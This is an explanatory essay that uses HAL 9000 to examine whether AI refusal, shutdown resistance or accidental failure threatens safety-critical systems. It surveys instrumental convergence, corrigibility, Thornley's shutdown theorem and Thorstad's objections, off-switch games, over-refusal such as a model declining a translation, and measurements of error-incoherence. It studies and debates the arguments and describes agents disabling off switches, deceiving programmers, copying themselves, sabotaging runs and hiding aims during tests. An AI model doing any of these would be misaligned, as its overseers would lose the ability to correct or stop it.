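# "I'm sorry, Dave": whether AI systems that refuse or act unexpectedly are a realistic danger in safety-critical settings

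## What HAL does in the film, and what people mean by the comparison

HAL 9000 is the computer that runs the spaceship Discovery One in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film that Stanley Kubrick directed and wrote with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. HAL talks and plays chess with the astronauts and controls most of the ship, including their life support. During the voyage it kills four of the five people on board. When the fifth, Dave Bowman, orders it to let him back into the ship, it answers, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." The line has become shorthand for a computer that will not obey. As people give AI systems more control over vehicles, machines and medical equipment, some also use it to express the worry that such a system will refuse an order, or do something nobody expected, when lives depend on it.

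The scene is harder to use as a guide to that worry than it looks, because much happens before HAL refuses to open the doors, and Kubrick's film and Clarke's books give different accounts of those events.

### The story in the film and in the books

In the film, HAL tells a television interviewer that no 9000 computer "has ever made a mistake or distorted information". It adds that the whole series is "by any practical definition of the words, foolproof and incapable of error". The fan site HAL 9000 (2017) lists both lines with time codes. HAL later reports that a control unit for the ship's antenna is about to fail. Bowman fetches the unit and finds nothing wrong with it. HAL suggests putting it back and letting it fail, so that the crew can confirm the problem. Mission Control, which has a twin of HAL on Earth, reports that HAL has made an error, and HAL blames human error. Bowman and his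 colleague Frank Poole then shut themselves in a pod, a small craft for work outside the ship, where they think HAL cannot hear them. They agree to disconnect HAL if it turns out to be wrong, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

When Poole goes out to replace the unit, HAL takes control of his pod and attacks him with it, and Poole tumbles away from the ship with a severed air line. While Bowman goes after him in a second pod, HAL turns off the life support of three crew members in hibernation. When Bowman returns, HAL refuses to open the doors. It tells him that the mission is too important for him to jeopardize, and that it knows about the plan to disconnect it and cannot allow that to happen. A course page at the University of Illinois reproduces the exchange. Bowman gets in through the emergency airlock without a helmet, goes to HAL's processor core and removes its memory modules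 one by one while HAL pleads with him to stop.

Kubrick does not explain in the film why HAL did any of this. After the disconnection, a recorded message reveals the true purpose of the voyage, which Bowman and Poole had not known. They were sent to investigate a radio signal that an alien object on the Moon sent towards Jupiter. In a 1969 interview, quoted in The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?*, Kubrick said that HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" because it could not accept evidence that it was fallible.

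In his novel *2001*, published a few months after the film came out, Clarke blamed HAL's behaviour on officials' orders to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. According to the LitCharts study guide to the novel, the strain of concealment leads HAL into mistakes, and it might still have coped had it not faced disconnection, which it takes for death. Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), gives a technical diagnosis. HAL's designer, Dr. Chandra, revives the computer and finds that it was built for "the accurate processing of information without distortion or concealment", and that the government then ordered it to conceal. Chandra calls the result a Hofstadter–Möbius loop. Hryszko (2026) explains in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* that killing the crew resolves the conflict because HAL no longer has to lie to them.

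These explanations are similar, but they support different lessons. In the 1968 novel, the contradiction explains HAL's mistakes, and the threat of disconnection then drives it to kill, so the murders look like self-defence. In *2010*, HAL kills to satisfy both orders at once. The cause there is a goal conflict, meaning that a system has aims or instructions it cannot all meet. A machine could have such a conflict without any wish to survive.

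The refusal at the pod bay doors happens only in the film. In the novel, Bowman stays on board after Poole's death and argues with HAL about waking the hibernating crew. HAL gives in when Bowman threatens to disconnect it, but then opens the airlocks and vents the ship's air into space.

### HAL in present-day terms

Discovery's life support is a safety-critical system, meaning one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Car brakes and insulin pumps are more familiar examples. A failure mode is a particular way a system can fail, and a single part can have several. The ship's doors can stay shut when somebody needs to come in, as in the film, or open when they should hold the air in, as in the novel. An engineer has to guard against both, but the obvious fix for the first, making the door always open on command, makes the second more likely.

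There are still practical reasons to put a computer in charge of such things. Smithsonian Magazine's *When We Go to Mars, Will We Have a Real-Life HAL 9000* says astronauts near Mars might wait up to 40 minutes for a reply from Earth. It quotes NASA's former chief scientist Ellen Stofan as saying "we need a nice HAL". Jeremy Frank, who leads work on automation for NASA's crewed missions, tells the magazine that crews should treat the AI as one more part of the ship, and that "sometimes your system lies to you", meaning that it will occasionally be wrong, like any instrument. Bowman and Poole do roughly what Frank advises when they check the antenna unit and distrust HAL's report. Poole dies, and Bowman nearly does, because HAL also controls the pods and the doors.

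People now compare HAL mostly with language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and has then been trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The text includes stories about machines like HAL, which may affect how the models behave. A model that only produces text can mislead people, but it cannot physically act on the world, for example by locking a door. From here on, "agent" means an AI model that takes actions through tools or machinery, as HAL does. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) notes that "AI agents" has no agreed definition, despite the current excitement about them.

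A guardrail is training or a filter meant to stop a model from giving certain outputs or taking certain actions. HAL appears to have had none that protected the crew, but Socrates, the computer in the earliest draft of the story, did. When its designer, as a demonstration, tells it to turn off the oxygen to two hibernating men, Socrates refuses, citing Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. In the film, HAL cuts off the hibernating crew members' life support without anyone asking. Since a guardrail works by making a machine disobey, disobedience alone cannot be what is wrong with HAL.

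### Three failures in one scene

HAL refuses an order to open the pod bay doors and tries to prevent its own disconnection, and nobody at Mission Control had foreseen that it would do either in this way. Because all of this happens within a minute of film, writers who invoke HAL can mean quite different things.

Some people mean refusal, where a system declines an instruction it has understood and could carry out. HAL's "can't" is misleading because the doors work. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the everyday example of a robot taxi whose passenger orders an illegal U-turn on an empty street. The taxi declines because the turn would break the law. Its designers may well have intended this, and nothing in the example suggests that the taxi would stop the passenger from switching it off. The paper also counts it as non-compliance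 when a household robot cannot fetch a sandwich because its battery is flat, but that is inability, which changing the robot's rules would not fix.

Refusals of this sort already happen. In *I'm sorry, Dave*, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson (2026) reports that Claude refused to translate one of his blog posts into Italian on the ground that the post dehumanized Roma people by setting them alongside wolves. A reader in Italy had tried the same thing and got a similar result. Hansson concedes that another attempt might well have succeeded, since such models rarely give the same answer twice. The only effect of the refusal was that he didn't get the translation. He goes on to ask whether such a system will next report its users and lock the doors until the authorities arrive. That is a much bigger step than he allows, because the system would need control of the lock and a readiness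 to act against the person using it.

Other writers who make the comparison are thinking of HAL's disconnection. *AI Shutdown Resistance* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, recalls that Bowman managed to shut HAL down and warns that real AI may be harder to stop. Shutdown resistance means that a system acts to prevent or delay being switched off, with or without a spoken refusal. For example, some unwanted programs on home computers restart every time the owner closes them, because someone wrote them to do so. They don't refuse a request, and their behavior wouldn't surprise anyone who had read the code. HAL starts resisting before its famous line, and has already killed Poole by the time Bowman asks it to open the doors.

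The remaining use of the comparison concerns unforeseen behaviour more than defiance. Rojas (2026), in *Forget Skynet*, considers HAL a better warning than Skynet, the computer that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films, because he thinks the real danger may be an AI that does not understand us. Unforeseen behaviour can also come from an ordinary breakdown. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020) discusses a 1981 newspaper cutting he kept about a robot that killed a repairman at a Kawasaki plant in Japan. By his account, the malfunctioning robotic arm pushed the man against a machine for milling gearwheels, which crushed him. The man had not followed the instructions for shutting the arm down before entering its workspace. The arm had not refused an order or resisted being switched off. Dennett suspects that the story reached a Philadelphia newspaper only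 because the machine was a robot, and readers could imagine that it had a mind.

These cases are easy to confuse. Mirsky gives the example of a factory arm that stops because a motor has failed, which an onlooker may take for disobedience. The categories can also overlap, since refusal and shutdown resistance describe what a system does, while "unforeseen" describes what its makers knew. A refusal can therefore also be unforeseen. It is still useful to separate them because evidence for one failure is often poor evidence for another. For example, a model's refusal to translate a blog post is very little evidence of whether it would interfere with its own off switch.

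The film never makes clear whether HAL's antenna report was an honest mistake or a deception. If it was a mistake, the trouble started with an error in a machine that everyone believed could not make one. Dennett thinks this belief is the weakest point in Clarke's story. HAL's name is short for "heuristically programmed algorithmic computer", and a heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves time by leaving some possibilities unexamined. A machine that works this way must sometimes be wrong, however rarely. Dennett quotes Alan Turing, who made the general point in 1946 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

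### Who is to blame when HAL kills

In an essay first published in the 1990s, Dennett asks whether HAL could be guilty of murder, which legally requires a guilty mind as well as a death. Purposes and beliefs are enough for a guilty mind, even without feelings, and Dennett argues that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, already had simple versions of both. He credits Deep Blue with the win because it found the winning moves and its programmers had not. But he does not think it could bear moral responsibility, because that requires beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires, so that one can examine and criticise one's reasons. Deep Blue showed little sign of this ability, but HAL seems to have it, for instance when it says that it cannot rid itself of a suspicion about the mission.

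Even so, HAL might have an excuse, and Dennett considers the ones that courts accept from people. HAL may have suffered something like a mental breakdown, or its training may have left it unable to respond to reasons, as brainwashing would. Or it may have acted under duress, because it believed that disconnection would end its existence. Dennett adds that disconnection was reversible, and that if HAL did not know this, its trainers might be to blame for not telling it.

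He gives no final verdict, and his best argument for the defence depends on knowing what HAL believed, which Clarke can state as the novelist but real investigators have no way to look up. With real systems too, blame spreads once one asks what information the machine had and who gave it its orders. Blame is also hard to place in Clarke's sequel. In the novel *2010*, the order to conceal comes directly from Heywood Floyd, the official in charge, while the 1984 film version clears Floyd and attributes the decision to the White House. The machine that killed the repairman at the Kawasaki plant is one that no court would call guilty, so danger has to be assessed separately from blame.

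### Three views of the danger

People who take HAL seriously as a warning fall roughly into three camps. The first believes that sufficiently capable machines will resist human control, because a system that pursues a goal has a reason to avoid being stopped. The second expects harm from accidents, in which machines make mistakes or misread what people want without opposing anyone. The third thinks the practical danger is that a system will refuse to help someone with a legitimate and urgent need, perhaps because of a guardrail meant to keep people safe.

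## The argument that a capable system will resist being stopped

People who expect capable machines to resist human control argue that a machine cannot finish its job if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It would have this reason even if it placed no value on its own existence, unlike HAL in Clarke's novel, who sees disconnection as death.

### Why almost any goal favours staying on

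The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument using the example of a chess-playing robot. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture to AI researchers, points out that the robot can't play chess while it is off. Any action that lets somebody turn it off scores very low, so the robot will act to prevent that. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) responds to engineers' common assurance that they can always unplug the machine. If the robot expects an engineer to keep trying, the paper argues, the robot has a reason to stop the engineer permanently, even by murder, because nothing in its chess goal counts against that.

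*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defines these drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro proposes counteracting them by building machines whose goals also give weight to other people. His chess robot is dangerous because its designers gave it no goals besides chess.

Real software seldom has a single clear goal, but Omohundro thinks advanced systems will come to behave as if they had one. Suppose a system prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles and waste fuel, and others can exploit it. A system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove such flaws. It will eventually maximise expected utility, meaning it scores each possible outcome, weights each score by the outcome's probability and picks the action with the highest total.

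The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general claim its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate aims help with nearly any final goal, because achieving them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is one of these aims. Under a fairly wide range of conditions, an agent that places no value on survival for its own sake would still care about it to some degree as a means. Greater intelligence would not prevent this, because in Bostrom's view almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He adds that software can copy itself, a complication that the comparison with HAL hides. The survival of one particular machine may therefore matter little to a system, while keeping its goals intact may matter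 a great deal, so it might accept the loss of a computer and still resist retraining.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sums up the argument as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published. An article in Scientific American explains that a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

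Bostrom says outright that artificial agents need not value survival at all, which answers the common objection that the thesis treats AI too much like an organism that evolved to survive. An opinion piece on the website Human Progress, which also starts from HAL, makes this objection. The piece argues more convincingly that designers can make a machine's goals conditional and keep them under outside control. The two sides disagree mostly about whether designers can do this reliably.

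### When resisting pays

Benson-Tilsen and Soares share the worry in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, but concede that the early arguments for it were "primarily philosophical". A small calculation makes the reasoning easier to check.

Suppose an agent gets a payoff of 1 for finishing a task and 0 if somebody switches it off first. It expects shutdown with probability *p*. It can prevent shutdown for certain, but doing so reduces its payoff by *c*, which could reflect time, energy, or a penalty its designers attached to disobedience. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected payoff is 1 − *p*. If it prevents shutdown, it gets 1 − *c*. The agent therefore resists whenever *c* is smaller than *p*.

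Let *p* be 0.3, so that leaving the switch alone is worth 0.7. If resisting lowers the payoff by 0.1, it is worth 0.9 and the agent resists. If resisting lowers the payoff by 0.5, it is worth only 0.5 and the agent leaves the switch alone. This second agent has the same goal as the first and is deterred by the larger loss, not moved by obedience. The incentive to resist grows with *p*. Once an operator has firmly decided to use the switch, *p* is close to 1, and the agent will resist unless doing so would lose nearly the full value of the task.

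An obvious fix is to reward the agent for shutting down. If shutdown is worth 0.8 instead of nothing, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.94. Resisting, which takes 0.1 off the reward, is still worth 0.9, so the agent now complies. But a designer can set the shutdown reward too high. If it is 1.5, leaving the switch alone is worth 1.15, and the agent would give up as much as 0.35 to make sure it is switched off.

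Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove a general form of both results. If the reward for shutdown is too low, the agent will give up some reward to make the button less likely to be pressed. If it is too high, the agent will give up some reward to make a press more likely, and might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press the button. In their simple model, the two incentives cancel out only if shutdown is worth exactly as much to the agent as the best it could achieve by carrying on, so a designer would have to know that value.

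Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. At a minimum, it must tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair a broken safety device or at least report it. It must also preserve its makers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems. An agent with a shutdown button should stop when someone presses it, neither prevent nor cause a press, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise do its job well. In 2015, they knew of no design that met all these requirements.

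Their concern was limited to systems that can consider disabling the shutdown code or talking their operators out of using it, since programmers can easily make an ordinary machine stop at the press of a button. They thought penalties for deception would be inadequate, because a capable agent would look for ways of misleading people that the penalty's wording did not cover. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster design that would burn the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted an agent with no incentive to resist, which is a much higher standard than merely not resisting.

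### Thornley's theorem

The worked example assumes an agent that assigns numbers to outcomes and maximises the average. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, tries to show that the same conclusion follows from much weaker assumptions, so it may also apply to real systems that behave less neatly. When he writes that an agent "prefers" something, he means that it acts as if it did.

His agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. These actions change how likely a press is and have no other effect on the future. The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

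- Its preference between two prospects stays the same whatever other options are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it expects to follow.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
- If two prospects are equally good in its eyes, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
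- If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a higher chance of getting A in place of B, and the reverse holds as well.

Any agent that fits this description and has a preference about whether somebody presses the button will reliably try to get the outcome it prefers, either by preventing a press or by causing one.

The argument therefore needs only a ranking of outcomes, not numerical values. In the terms of the worked example, *c* is zero here because the system loses nothing by tampering, so even the slightest preference for staying on is enough to make it resist.

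That leaves open whether useful agents have such preferences and whether they would give something up to act on them. Thornley proves a theorem about each question. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it prefers more facts to fewer when runs are the same length. If each run can yield zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can compare any two prospects and does so consistently, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In at least 30, it prefers either the shorter or the longer run, so it cares when it shuts down.

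Under Thornley's assumptions, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to prevent a shutdown. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts in the next period than 50 in this one, which requires only modest patience for a useful machine. It will then give up the 50 facts and spend the effort on preventing a shutdown, so that it can discover the 101 later. A designer cannot simply remove this patience, because it helps make the agent useful.

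Thornley offers the theorems as a guide for designers, not as a prediction that future systems will satisfy his conditions. Designers can be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if they are sure that it violates at least one condition. He briefly reviewed the conditions and found none that a useful agent could clearly violate in a way that also kept it safe.

### Thorstad's objections

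The philosopher David Thorstad grants that staying on would help a machine achieve many goals. But in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he argues that much more is needed to show that people could not stop a dangerous machine.

A system may have many goals, and staying on can serve one while damaging another, such as respect for what people want. Suppose that in the worked example the agent counts the effort of resisting as a loss of 0.1 and going against a person's request as a further loss of 0.25. The total loss of 0.35 exceeds *p*, which is 0.3, so the agent that used to resist now complies. Whether a system resists depends on what else it cares about and how much, and the claim that survival is useful is not enough to determine either.

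Having a reason to do something does not make an agent likely to do it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Bostrom, in stating the instrumental convergence thesis, goes in a single sentence from what would be useful to what agents are likely to pursue, and Thorstad wants a separate argument for that step.

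His last step concerns the stakes. Even if a system resists shutdown in some situations, it may not do so where carrying on would lead to catastrophe, because a catastrophe would ruin most of the goals it might have. To reach the alarming conclusion, one has to assume that the system gives no weight to human welfare, or that some other goal outweighs it. (He makes the same complaint about a well-known shutdown experiment, in which no serious harm was at stake.)

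This last objection is weaker for safety-critical systems than for catastrophes, by which Thorstad means human extinction or something comparably permanent. A system that delivers drugs on a hospital ward could kill a patient by refusing to stop, and a single death would not interfere with most of its other goals. His points about competing goals, and about reasons that nobody acts on, apply equally well on the ward.

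Thorstad argues against Thornley's theorem with the example of his dog. The dog would rather eat something revolting it has found on a walk than leave it, but it drops the thing when Thorstad tells it to. Its preference changes when it hears the command. In Thornley's setting, nobody has asked the agent to do anything. If a person asks it to shut down, an agent that respects people's wishes is no longer indifferent to whether it tampers with the shutdown button, so one of the theorem's six assumptions fails.

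The request also gives the agent information, since people seldom ask a machine to stop without cause. Russell proposes a similar remedy, which is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. Suppose a robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 1 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −1. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average. If the owner would let a good plan go ahead and switch the robot off before a bad one, waiting is worth 0.6 on average, so the robot does better by leaving the owner in control of the switch.

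However, the owner has to know which plans are good. If the owner presses the switch at random half the time, waiting is worth only 0.1, and the robot does better by going ahead. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the human and the machine each know things the other does not, giving either of them more information can make the machine defer less. Uncertainty also helps only with questions that the designers left open. Soares and colleagues describe a machine that is unsure what satisfies people but sure that their inner satisfaction is what counts. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

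### What Thornley and others can say in reply

Two years before Thorstad's paper, Thornley had already addressed the suggestion that an agent might simply dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Engineers could try to train this aversion by rewarding the agent whenever it leaves a person free to press the button. Thornley worries that nobody could tell what the agent had learned. It might avoid the tricks it met in training but still be willing to build a decoy button or get another agent to block access to the real one.

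The aversion might also be too weak. The agent above complied because disobeying would have lost it 0.35 in all and gained it only 0.3. If the same agent comes across an opportunity worth 10 where training offered 1, it resists, because preventing shutdown brings 9.65 and leaving the switch alone brings 7. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) draws on a non-Archimedean scale of value, which could avoid this. On such a scale, no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another, so a large enough prize could not lead the agent to disobey.

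Thorstad answers that engineers would need to train this special aversion only if the agent were otherwise inclined to cause disasters and ignore requests to stop, and he wants somebody to show that it would be. A dog that sometimes disobeys will still not eat its owner. His point about the burden of proof is fair, but people know what to expect of dogs from long experience, and they have much less experience with capable AI agents.

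Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives Bostrom some support. Gallow finds that rational agents whose desires are drawn at random would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. Keeping one's desires is on Bostrom's list, and it bears more directly on resistance to retraining than on resistance to the off switch.

Thornley's own remedy is to drop the assumption that an agent can compare any two prospects. An agent might prefer more facts to fewer within a run of a given length but have no preference between a short run and a long one. It would then have nothing to gain by delaying its shutdown. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents to behave roughly like this in small grid worlds, where they collect coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. He objects that such an agent chooses at random between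 a short game and a long one, even when the long one offers far more coins. A hospital monitor that had no preference about how long it kept working would do its job poorly.

### Which premises can be tested

The argument applies only to an agent that chooses actions based on their expected consequences. The agent must know that people can switch it off, be able to interfere with this, and achieve its goals less well when it is off. This loss must also outweigh the agent's reasons not to resist, including any weight it gives to people's instructions.

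Researchers can test most of this on existing systems, at least in simulation. They can check whether a model notices a shutdown mechanism and is able to disable it. If resistance comes from a calculation like the one above, it should become more common as they make shutdown likelier and less common as they increase the penalty for resisting. If the model has merely misread its instructions, clearer wording should stop the resistance, and the penalty should matter little. Following Thorstad's point about the dog, researchers could also compare a model that has received a direct request, with a reason, to one that only expects to be switched off.

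Thornley's worry about narrow training is also testable. Engineers could train a model against some ways of tampering and see whether it avoids others. Thorstad criticises a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár that in effect assumes training does not carry over to new situations. Krakovna and Kramár treat every goal that fits an agent's behaviour in training as equally likely, and conclude that an agent in an unfamiliar setting with many ways to carry on will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that a model which has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He is surely right that training carries over to some extent, but experiments are needed to find out how far it carries over to off switches.

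It is much harder to find out what a system would do when the stakes are far higher than in any test, because nobody can stage a real disaster to see whether it stops. A designer may do better to increase what the system would have to give up to avoid being stopped. Thornley asks whether people can make manipulating the button require an impatient agent to give up more than it would accept, and *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, also identifies this condition. Thornley gives MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, as an example of a machine that people can certainly stop. It doesn't represent the possibility of being turned off and has no means of preventing it, so its preferences make no difference. An agent that runs equipment and talks to its operators has more options, and a cut-off switch beyond its reach would remove only some of them.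 It might still copy itself to another computer or persuade the person at the switch to wait.

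## The argument that AI fails by accident, not by intent

An agent that resists shutdown in the way Omohundro and Thornley describe must keep a goal and pursue it consistently. People who expect AI to fail by accident doubt that real systems are that consistent. They expect AI to cause harm the way machines in factories, aircraft and power stations already do, by making mistakes, behaving erratically, or following badly written instructions exactly.

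### Accidents in which every part works

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have accidents however carefully people run them. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains the two properties he blamed. In a system with interactive complexity, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Discovery One is tightly coupled because one computer runs the doors, the pods and the life support. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because he thought them inevitable. He concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

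Perrow mostly had failing parts in mind, but the engineer Nancy Leveson points out that an accident can happen when no part has failed. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) gives the examples of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost on its first flight, and the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe. In both cases, every component did what its designers had planned, but the designers had misunderstood what the components would do together.

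Leveson also discusses an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot wanted to steer by a radio beacon called Rozo, which his chart marked with an R. He typed R into the flight computer, where the letter stood for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations, any of which would account for the error, including the pilot's haste, the mismatch between chart and computer, poor training and the lack of an international standard. The computer carried out the pilot's instruction, which is almost the reverse of HAL's refusal.

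AI agents can go wrong in the same way. An agent on a long job has to compress its record of earlier steps to save space. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes how compression can drop a safety rule given at the start because the task hasn't involved it since. The agent may then do something the operator had expressly forbidden, even though the compression kept what was relevant to the task, as designed, and the model followed the instructions that remained.

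In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) complain that AI developers mostly test and improve components. A benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, measures only the model, but the whole system also includes other software, operators and managers under pressure. Their example of bad specification is a model that helped decide which US patients should get extra care. Its developers used patients' past healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients spend less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been worried about bias.

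Kroll and colleagues also reject the whole question of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. That goes too far, because an analysis of the whole system would need to establish whether one of its parts might work against its operators.

### Consistent and inconsistent failure

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) made the accident view testable. He noticed that the usual fear of a superintelligent machine with the wrong goal assumes the machine will be "supercoherent", meaning that everything it does will serve that goal. But he describes humans, the smartest living creatures, as a "hot mess" whose aims shift and undermine one another.

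He backed this up with a small survey of 15 people. Four drew up a list of 60 AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by how well their behaviour fitted a single consistent goal. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is evidence about people's impressions, and it has little bearing on danger, because a government with muddled aims can still do far more harm than a more coherent entity such as a beetle.

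Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced impressions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team. They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, when the model fails the same way every time, to 1, when its failures have no consistent direction.

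Suppose two systems each attempt 100 tasks many times, and both fail in 20% of runs. A success scores 1 and a failure scores 0.

System A always fails the same 20 of 100 tasks and never fails the others. On each of the 20, its average score is 0, one point short of perfect, so bias² is 1. Its score never changes, so variance is 0. The total error is 20, all from bias, so the error-incoherence is 0.

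System B succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Its average score is 0.8, which is 0.2 below a perfect score, so its bias² is 0.04 per task. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16 per task. Over 100 tasks, bias adds 4 and variance adds 16, for the same total error of 20. The error-incoherence is 16 divided by 20, or 0.8.

The two systems call for different precautions. Once operators know which 20 tasks System A does badly, they can stop assigning it those tasks. System B may fail at any task, so operators cannot do the same with it, but if it fails, a second attempt will usually succeed.

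### What Hägele and colleagues found

The team worked in the summer of 2025, in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. All are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The tasks included multiple-choice tests of science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and real software faults for the models to repair (SWE-bench). The team also asked the models about themselves, for example whether they would accept changes to their goals.

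They collected at least 30 samples for each question. On the science and general-knowledge tests, they made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples. They scored the software repairs with a pass/fail calculation like the one above, applied to the automatic checks that a repair has to pass. For multiple choice, they mainly used a related formula that compares probabilities, and other versions gave similar results.

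Their firmest result is that error-incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer, across all the tasks and leading models they measured. In software repair, it rose with the number of actions. Since models reason longer about harder questions, difficulty might explain this. The team therefore also compared attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent. This is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency. On some questions, long arguments can plausibly reach more of the possible answers than short ones, whichever model writes them.

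The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of MMLU questions. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though these results were quite noisy. The team then trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The team interprets this to mean that the models learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably.

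In one example relevant to HAL, the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, and it switched between the two available answers on almost every attempt. This example is not typical, since they chose it because its answers were among the most variable in the data. When they removed the answer options from such questions and let the models write freely, the answers generally varied more as the reasoning got longer. A model with a settled and openly stated wish to survive would presumably give the same answer each time. However, the models were answering questions about disconnection, not facing it, so their answers may not show how they would act. A model that fought its operators half the time would also still be dangerous.

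Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. They give two reasons. Language models do not pursue goals by nature, and training them to do so is difficult. Small deviations also build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them.

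They make an important exception for bad specification. They expect bias to dominate a capable model's errors if developers train it towards a badly chosen goal, because the model will pursue that goal reliably. The healthcare model is a modest example, since it would underestimate the same patients every time it ran.

### What the measure leaves out

Error-incoherence measures what share of a system's error is incoherent, not how often the system fails or how much harm its failures do. Suppose System B improves until it fails only 1% of the time on every task. Its total error falls from 20 to 1, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.8 to 0.99. A larger model can therefore score as more incoherent simply because it fails less often.

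The blogger RobertM makes a similar point in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would count as almost wholly incoherent, and asks why that should reassure anyone. He also objects that the paper's summary stresses the cases in which larger models were more incoherent, when by his reading larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. His complaint about size is fair, but he accepts that the team could honestly have reported a result about length. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had confused people, and the revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

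A mistake that a model makes every time counts as bias. If the longer tasks had simply been too hard for the models, the models would have failed consistently and error-incoherence would have fallen. So a reader of RobertM's post was wrong to argue that even the result about length is trivial because harder tasks naturally produce more mistakes.

A more serious problem is that inconsistency and accident are different things. System A may fail its 20 tasks only because it never learned how to do them, which is not intent. System B might deliberately sabotage a fifth of its runs and still have an error-incoherence of 0.8. The measure also cannot detect a model that conceals a harmful aim during testing.

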